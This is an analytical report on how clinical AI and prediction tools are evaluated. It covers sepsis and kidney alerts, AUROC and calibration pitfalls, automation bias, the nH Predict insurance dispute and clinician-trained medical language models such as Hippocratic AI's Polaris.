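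The numbers below are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 70% | 40% |
| Survivors when everyone got radiotherapy | 70 | 40 |
| Survivors when only slow-growing tumours got it | 70 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because withholding the treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

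A calibration check would have given a warning here, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. More generally, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after it has changed who gets treated, the change made no difference to patients' outcomes. If outcomes had changed, the old predictions would no longer match them. A useful tool should therefore lose some of its calibration. For example, if an alert leads staff to prevent half of the injuries it predicts, the predicted rate will be twice the recorded rate.

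AUROC can also fall because a tool is helping the patients it ranks as high-risk. The researchers suggest considering this when interpreting results such as Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis alert. An alert that prevented sepsis in the patients it flagged would lower its own AUROC. But this effect can't explain the drop in AUROC in the later Michigan study, which compared scores for the same patients under the same care.

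The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting with moderate treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The paper doesn't identify a hospital where this has happened, but it describes a real practice that carries the risk. Doctors use scores such as the Manchester score to identify small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook and spare them treatment that seems futile. This may be right if the treatment is harsh and helps them little, but a prediction of early death is not evidence that the treatment would help them little.

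### When a tool changes its own training data

A tool that works will also change the records that developers use to retrain it. In the kidney example, 80 patients had a predicted risk of 20%, and 16 of them had an injury. Suppose staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of these injuries. The next records will include only 8 injuries among 80 such patients, so a model retrained on them will predict a risk of 10%. This is below the alert threshold, so the alerts stop, staff no longer step in, and injuries go back up to 16. The next retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats, so the hospital loses the tool's benefit half of the time. The asthma rule arose in the same way, except that doctors had recognised the danger without a tool.

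Retraining the radiotherapy model does more lasting damage. In the new records, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the retrained model predicts 20% survival. This makes the case for withholding radiotherapy look even stronger. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated and will stay that way. Because nobody with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy any more, the new records contain no evidence that it would help them.

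The remedy is to record who saw each alert and what they did in response. Developers can then train a model to predict the outcome under a given treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this over ordinary outcome prediction when the aim is to improve treatment. It still requires data on similar patients, some who had the treatment and some who didn't. A hospital could get this data by hiding the alert for a few randomly chosen patients, but if it already believed the alert worked, it would have to justify that to the patients.

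### Prompt and slow responses to TREWS

To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, but few do. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts based on machine learning measured clinical results in real use.

The largest of the three covered the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which the computer scientist Suchi Saria and her colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five Johns Hopkins sites used it over two years. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they got antibiotics. It compared those whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or nurse within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock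 Metabolism* (2026) reports that, after adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% and 18%.

Prompt responses were not randomly assigned to alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* mentions that slow responses may have come from small or overwhelmed teams, whose patients could do worse with or without an alert. The next table shows an invented case in which prompt confirmation has no effect.

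| Ward | Death rate | Prompt: patients (deaths) | Slow: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 13% | 800 (104) | 200 (26) |
| Crowded | 21% | 400 (84) | 600 (126) |
| Both | 17% | 1,200 (188) | 800 (152) |

On each ward, patients in the prompt and slow groups die at the same rate. But across all wards combined, 15.7% of the prompt group die, compared with 19.0% of the slow group, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

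The Johns Hopkins researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but this doesn't account for how busy the staff were. Crowding alone would have to raise the death rate by eight points to produce the whole difference, which seems like a lot, so it may explain only part of it. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst, that could also bias the result in the other direction.

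A bigger limitation is that the slow group also had TREWS, so even if prompt responses save lives, the study can't show how many more patients would have died in a hospital without the alert. Commentators have still treated the study as stronger evidence than it is. For example, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes it as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

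### What the FDA saw before it cleared the device

Saria founded Bayesian Health to develop the technology. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the company's sepsis device for sale. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the decision as "substantially equivalent", which means equivalent to a device already on the market. The company says its device is the first cleared AI device that monitors patients for sepsis continuously.

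Bayesian Health's summary for the FDA (2026) describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out cases that were clearly free of sepsis. Doctors reviewed all the others and decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. The doctors' judgments are a better label than billing codes, and they can include patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters, or 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It missed the company's target, which was for the lower end of this interval to be above 80%. It met the matching target for patients without sepsis, leaving 89.5% of them unflagged. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, a PPV of 11.7%. The FDA accepted the evidence as a whole, partly because only about 3% of encounters in these hospitals involved sepsis. Sepsis ImmunoScore, the device it was compared with, is only for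 patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The inputs include medications and consultation orders, so label leakage is possible, as with the first Epic alert. The summary gives no separate result for flags that came before staff acted. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that the device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. That may be true of many flags, but the published figures can't confirm it.

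The summary also contains no data on deaths, organ damage or time to treatment. Saria told Healthcare Dive that the company's deployments "proved it works at the bedside". The evidence for this claim is the comparison of prompt and slow responses. The company plans to keep monitoring the device on the market, chiefly through the same measures of correct and incorrect flags. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's guidance for this emphasis, because a tool can predict well after release and still harm patients.

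### Before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a deep learning model that alerts emergency nurses to possible sepsis and makes no prediction for patients who are too unlike those in its training data. Two emergency departments at San Diego's university hospitals introduced it, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

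The headline result is a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the death rate, or 22 lives saved in five months. The recorded death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and chance could easily produce such a difference. The 1.9 points are the gap between 9.5% and the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER, after adjusting for season, long-term trends and how ill patients were. Adjusting for season was sensible, because the alert ran from December to April. But more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the predicted rise from 10.3% to 11.4%, which did not happen, and the confidence interval for the benefit runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

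The patients who counted as septic may also have changed. The study identified cases using Sepsis-3, which relies partly on clinicians' orders, so orders prompted by the alert may have added cases, as they may have in live tests of Epic's second version. The hospitals recorded 7.2 cases of sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day afterwards, about 110 more than expected over the whole period. If these extra cases were mild and 2% of the patients died, the death rate among the other patients with sepsis was still 10.3%. The study can't rule out that the alert added mild cases, but winter infections could equally account for the increase, and the average severity of the recorded cases didn't change.

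The share of patients who received all the recommended steps of sepsis care rose slightly, from 48.3% to 53.4%. The researchers think this happened because nurses told doctors about the alerts. When a nurse answered an alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately", patients got antibiotics about 20 hours earlier than when a nurse closed it without such an answer. But antibiotics also came about 19 hours earlier when the nurse answered that treatment or tests were already in progress, and in those cases the alert can't have been the reason. Sepsis that is easy to recognise probably gets both a quick answer and quick antibiotics.

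Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish cause and effect, and that they didn't examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) shows why such limits matter. In Verma and colleagues' evaluation of another machine learning tool, deaths fell after the tool was introduced, but when the researchers compared this with the trend in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a newer study of an alert that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team. The same caution applies there, because the study found an association between the alert and lower mortality, which doesn't establish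 that the alert was the cause.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Randomisation removes most of these doubts, because patients are assigned to the alert at random. The most striking result comes from an early trial of 142 patients, mostly in intensive care, which compared a hospital's existing sepsis detector with the same detector plus a machine-learned alert. Sixteen of 75 patients died without the new alert and six of 67 died with it, and the average stay was 13.0 days without it and 10.3 with it. The death rate was 58% lower with the alert, a far larger reduction than faster antibiotics would normally achieve. There were so few deaths that a handful of patients could account for much of the difference, and the staff knew which patients had the new alert.

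Later trials have mainly found faster treatment. At MetroHealth, patients got antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner with the Epic alert, but the number of deaths did not change significantly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial of 574 septic patients in a Thai hospital. With the alert, 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The model had an AUROC of 0.93, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The hospital already treated most patients within an hour without the alert, so there was little delay to remove. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* also lists a randomised study by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured.

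These trials were too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths. If COMPOSER lowers the death rate from 11.4% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 4,000 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results of these small trials are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. Larger trials are feasible. Critical Care Reviews describes one, SCREEN, which tested a simpler, rule-based sepsis alert in five hospitals. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in stages, in random order, so researchers could compare them with wards that had not yet switched.

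A better example of a prediction that helped comes from outside sepsis. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial in which software read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease when doctors got the alert and 2.4% when they did not. This was a secondary result, and its confidence interval is very wide, from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction. High-risk patients whose doctors got the alert also received more intensive care, as one would expect if the alert caused the difference in deaths.

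### Kidney alerts that are right and don't help

Alerts for acute kidney injury usually rely on a rule that checks whether creatinine has risen by a set amount. Doctors define the injury by the same rise, so the alerts are correct almost by definition. If accurate information were enough to improve care, these alerts would have improved it.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes the first randomised trial of them, which F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran at the University of Pennsylvania with 2,393 patients. After seven days, patients whose doctors got the alert did not differ from the other patients on a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Doctors who got the alert called in kidney specialists no more often than the others and prescribed just as many drugs that can harm the kidneys.

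In a later Chinese trial, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*) tested the alert together with a list of recommended steps on 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed more kidney injuries and intervened more often, but patients' kidneys recovered no better. So a correct alert can fail because staff ignore it or because their response doesn't help.

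An alert may even do harm. Wilson and colleagues tested one at six American hospitals in a second randomised trial, published in 2021, and at some of them deaths were higher among patients whose doctors got the alert. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* also notes that the results varied substantially between the hospitals. The cause is unclear. It may be chance, because looking at six hospitals separately gives six opportunities to find an unusual one. The warning about the kidneys may also have pushed doctors towards treatments that were wrong for a particular patient, such as giving fluids to someone whose heart couldn't cope with them or stopping a drug the patient badly needed.

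*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with fewer kidney injuries getting worse, but not with fewer deaths. They were also associated with more dialysis, which could mean that doctors caught serious cases in time or treated some patients needlessly.

The average effect of an alert can be zero even if it helps some patients and harms others. Researchers reanalysed the Pennsylvania trial with uplift modelling, which predicts how much an action changes a patient's outcome instead of predicting the patient's risk. They could do this because the trial had used the alert for some patients and withheld it for similar ones. Older patients, women and people whose creatinine was low at the start, in whom the injury tends to develop slowly, seemed to benefit most. This result needs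 testing in further trials, because a search through many subgroups will usually find some that appear to benefit.

*Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a trial that uses a model to sort patients with sepsis into types by their temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. In earlier data, patients of one type, with low blood pressure but otherwise normal signs, survived more often when given balanced fluids (whose salts are closer to those of blood) than when given ordinary saline. The trial follows up this finding by randomly assigning whether the doctor gets an alert suggesting a switch to balanced fluids when the model identifies such a patient.

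## Do clinicians catch the errors that training leaves?

Wrong labels and changes in the patient population would matter much less if doctors reliably rejected a tool's bad advice. David Kenny of IBM relied on this assumption when he told Congress that critical decisions need human judgement, and Memorial Sloan Kettering did the same when it said that Watson should only supplement a doctor's judgement.

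To reject a false alert from the kidney tool, a nurse needs a few minutes to open the patient's record. She also needs information that the model lacked, because rereading the same inputs will often lead her to the same conclusion. She has to know enough about kidneys to see that the score doesn't fit the patient, and she must be free to overrule it without getting into trouble. If any of these is missing, the error will probably get through. The general doctors in Mongolia who followed nearly all of Watson's suggestions lacked the knowledge, and the doctors who barely corrected the cost-based care score lacked the information.

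### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested how well clinicians resist a bad model's predictions. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each assessed two patients without help, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia.

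According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the predictions. The explanations were images meant to show which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Regulators had suggested that explanations would help doctors notice a model's mistakes.

The unaided accuracy in the table comes from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The changes come from Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

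| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 73% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | about 77% |
| Biased model without explanations | about 62% |
| Biased model with explanations | about 64% |

Showing clinicians explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray helps only a reader who knows it is the wrong part, and many hospital doctors are not experts in reading X-rays.

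With explanations, clinicians gained about four points of accuracy from the ordinary model and lost about nine from the biased one. At those rates, a tool that was sound for most patients and biased for the rest would raise average accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than about a third of patients. But clinicians would be less accurate for the affected patients than with no tool at all, and the average would not show this.

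The clinicians were answering a survey, so they couldn't examine the patient or order another test, either of which might have exposed the error. But they also didn't have a ward of other patients waiting.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent by review, because the nurse has no alert to review when the kidney tool never flags a patient.

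*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

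| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, even though they could see the images themselves. A deployed tool would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to stay alert.

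*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals with similar results. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Tools tend to be most attractive in these conditions, where specialists are scarce and the question is difficult.

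Doctors don't always defer to a tool, and they sometimes reject advice that would have helped. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual resources, and the difference was not significant. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it must have ignored or failed to obtain much of what it could have provided.

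A trial in real clinics also provides some evidence against automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted patients' consultations with specialists. If doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's output wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its errors, because a few bad decisions caused by wrong advice would barely change the notes as a whole.

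### Alert fatigue

When a tool is usually wrong, staff may stop taking its alerts seriously. This is called alert fatigue, and researchers have mostly measured it on drug safety alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, high doses or dangerous combinations. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts.

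A high override rate can result from careful review as well as from carelessness. At a threshold of 20%, the kidney tool flags 100 patients, of whom 33 have the injury. Perfect reviewers would override the 67 false alerts and act on all 33 true ones. Tired reviewers who overrode 67 alerts at random would act on only about 11 of the patients with the injury, and sensitivity would fall from 66% to 22%. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

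Clinicians are understandably tempted to dismiss every alert. A nurse at Mass General Brigham who dismissed every alert from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model would be right nearly nine times out of ten. Each dismissal would also leave the nurse more time for patients who are plainly ill.

A hospital setting an alert threshold therefore has to know how many alerts its staff can examine properly, as well as how the model performs. Staff may catch fewer cases with a tool that flags 80% of them than with one that flags 60% and sends a third as many alerts.

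### Does using a tool erode the skill to check it?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer systems highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. Doctors who come to rely on the highlighting may get worse at noticing growths that the system misses.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, as *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports. The drop of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

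Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, though. The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after were different people. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen with no change in the doctors. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to the system's help and paid less attention on days when it was off, which could happen more quickly.

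Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite among beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study covered only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. Highlighting may teach beginners what to look for and also make experienced doctors less watchful. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) still describes the evidence on both effects as scarce, and notes that studies in routine practice have questioned whether the systems find more growths.

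### The dispute over nH Predict

In most of these experiments, clinicians were free to disagree with the tool. The dispute over nH Predict is mainly about whether staff had that freedom.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Many of their members need a stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital, and the insurer pays only while it considers the stay medically necessary. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, manages this care for several insurers. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients.

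Length of stay is a proxy target for how long a patient needs care, so even an accurate estimate of it can mislead. Past patients may have gone home because they had recovered, because they could no longer pay or because their insurer had stopped paying.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported on the tool for STAT in 2023. Their first article, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), by the Association of Health Care Journalists, summarises what the reporters found at UnitedHealth. naviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later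 within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's reviewing doctors deferred to the algorithm. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that staff who didn't comply risked losing their jobs.

For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT describes the 1% as an overall target, so a manager could presumably let one patient stay longer if others left early. But how quickly one patient recovers doesn't depend on the others, so the target would still give staff a reason to end some stays too soon.

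*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on the insurers' internal documents. It found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Refusals for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while the company's refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed. A 2022 naviHealth presentation described a coordinator using nH Predict to determine a patient's best placement, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this was a mistake and that the tool did not decide admissions.

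The inquiry did not establish that an algorithm refused anyone. The investigators called the refusal rates troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion, and warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" an algorithm's recommendations. The rates also concern admission to a facility, whereas the main accusation against nH Predict is that it cut stays short.

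UnitedHealth rejects the accusation. Its lawyers say in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care in time. They say that care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve care but not refuse it, and refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. These doctors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool, according to the memorandum.

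The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. A patient with a short predicted stay may be reviewed sooner, so a prediction could affect when cover ends even if every refusing doctor ignored it. The insurer could therefore be right that doctors make every refusal while the tool still influences which patients are refused. Whether it does in practice depends on how independent the doctors are, which the two sides dispute.

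The lawsuit, which patients' families filed in November 2023, has not settled this. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on contract continue. These concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) told the parties to propose new dates for other steps. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no decision on whether the tool was misused.

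Many accounts of the case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the families' complaint, where it is the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so this isn't the error rate for all refusals.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed, or about 17% of all refusals. For refusals that naviHealth issued, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong, but the 82% that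 nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong. The report does not mention AI, but it shows that review by the insurer or its contractor let many doubtful refusals through.

### When clinicians and tools do better together

Review works best when the clinician and the tool make different mistakes. If a radiologist and a program each miss 20 of 100 cancers, and their misses are unrelated, only about four cancers will be missed by both. A radiologist who could recognise the program's correct findings would then catch the rest. But a program trained on the same radiologist's labels may miss the same 20, and working together would then catch no more cancers. Training a model to agree with doctors can therefore make doctors less useful as a check on it.

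In 2016, Dayong Wang and colleagues tested software on slides of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. The software had an AUROC of 0.925 and a pathologist had 0.966. When the researchers combined the two sets of answers, the AUROC rose to 0.995. The pathologist had judged the slides independently, and a formula combined the answers, so automation bias could not affect the result. A doctor who sees the software's answer first might not do as well.

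Clinicians can also benefit from seeing a model's output themselves. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and the further rise to 88.5% with the explanation was not statistically significant. Part of the first gain may have come from looking at the scans a second time. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial also found a larger share of cancers with AI.

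The specialists in these studies knew how to read the images, so they could compare the output with the evidence. The pathologist and the neurosurgeons also formed an opinion before they had any help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found a sign of over-reliance, but it cites other research suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had training in AI or the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

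Some favourable results come from studies that did not test the hardest part of the job, recognising wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. Clinicians who accept every suggestion would score very well in such a study. To measure whether they catch errors, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often clinicians reject it.

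Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the tool's would keep their judgment independent, but it takes time. A hospital that bought the tool to help its doctors work faster may not want to add this step.

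## Do language models taught by clinicians avoid these failures?

Most of the tools described so far return a score or choose from a fixed list. Newer ones use language models, which write their answers in sentences, and clinicians help train some of them. Training by clinicians is much closer to what a hospital board imagines when it hears "supervised" than fitting a model to billing codes is. But this training rewards answers that clinicians approve of, and a trial in Kenyan clinics found that doctors' approval does not always correspond to patients' recovery.

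### What serves as the label

Developers usually train a medical language model in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Given the words "the patient was bleeding, so the doctor stopped the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the label is the word that came next in the original text. The model learns from outdated guidelines in the same way as from current ones, and no doctor checks each document first.

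In the second stage, called fine-tuning, clinicians write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. The labels are now experts' words, much as Watson's labels were experts' choices of treatment.

In the third stage, clinicians rate answers that the model has written. A common method is to show them two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that

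probability that a clinician prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that the clinician chooses A is 73%. The reward model is an ordinary supervised model whose label is the clinician's choice. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Suppose a parent asks about a child with a fever, and the model can give a short, reassuring answer or a longer one that adds that a stiff neck or a rash that doesn't fade needs emergency care. If seven out of ten busy clinicians prefer the short answer because it is clearer, training pushes the model towards it. Nearly all the children recover either way, but a child with meningitis needs the warning. The clinicians never find out what happened to any child, so their ratings can't correct the mistake.

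### Hippocratic AI's clinicians

In 2023, Hippocratic AI's investors cited clinician feedback as a sign of safety, and the company has since built a large business on that feedback. Its AI agents phone patients to prepare them for procedures, follow up on chronic illnesses and book appointments. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, clinicians can write scripts for new agents, which other nurses and doctors review. Hippocratic AI says that more than 7,500 American clinicians have made over 725,000 test calls, grading what the agent says by how much harm it could do.

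*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's own paper, explains that these grades also serve as training labels for the models that check the main model's work and for the automated raters that score every call. The table gives the paper's results for successive versions of the company's system, Polaris.

| Advice | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
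|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
| Severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

This is far more testing than IBM did for Watson, and it examines what the system tells people rather than its exam scores. The paper rejects the assumption that "safety can be inferred from training data quality alone".

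The results also suggest that the checks around the main model matter at least as much as its own training. In one comparison, GPT-4o made errors in 15.0% of decisions about passing a patient to a human, and Hippocratic AI's main model made errors in 7.4%. The full system, which has more than 30 supervising models, made errors in 0.07%, about 99% fewer than the main model alone.

However, clinicians both train the system and judge its answers. If nurses tend to overlook a certain drug interaction, they won't teach the system about it or mark the system down for missing it. The test was also too small to rule out rare severe errors. For the last version in its main pre-release study, the company reports 99.58% correct advice, with a confidence interval that implies roughly 60,000 calls. Finding no severe errors in that many calls is consistent with a true rate of up to one in 20,000. At that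 rate, the more than 200 million patient interactions the company reports would include about 10,000 severe errors, though the true number could be far lower.

Most of the evidence on patients is about whether they engage with the calls. In one colorectal cancer programme, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to a home screening test, against 7.1% of English speakers. This is encouraging for a group that is usually screened less, but the study had no comparison group phoned by human callers, so it doesn't show how much the AI helped. Company staff co-wrote this study and most of the other outcome studies the paper cites.

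Outsiders regularly test proprietary models from OpenAI and Google, though they need access to do so. An early objection from the writer Thomas Dinsmore, relayed by Telehealth and Telecare Aware, therefore goes too far in claiming that independent benchmarks are impossible with a proprietary model. Hippocratic AI released the newest version of its model, Polaris 6 Ultra, in November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*, reports an 18-point gain on the company's internal benchmark after reinforcement learning.

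The company reduces risk partly by not letting its agents diagnose, prescribe or handle hospice care. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, its chief executive describes a hospice-related use in which the technology failed to give families the emotional support they needed.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

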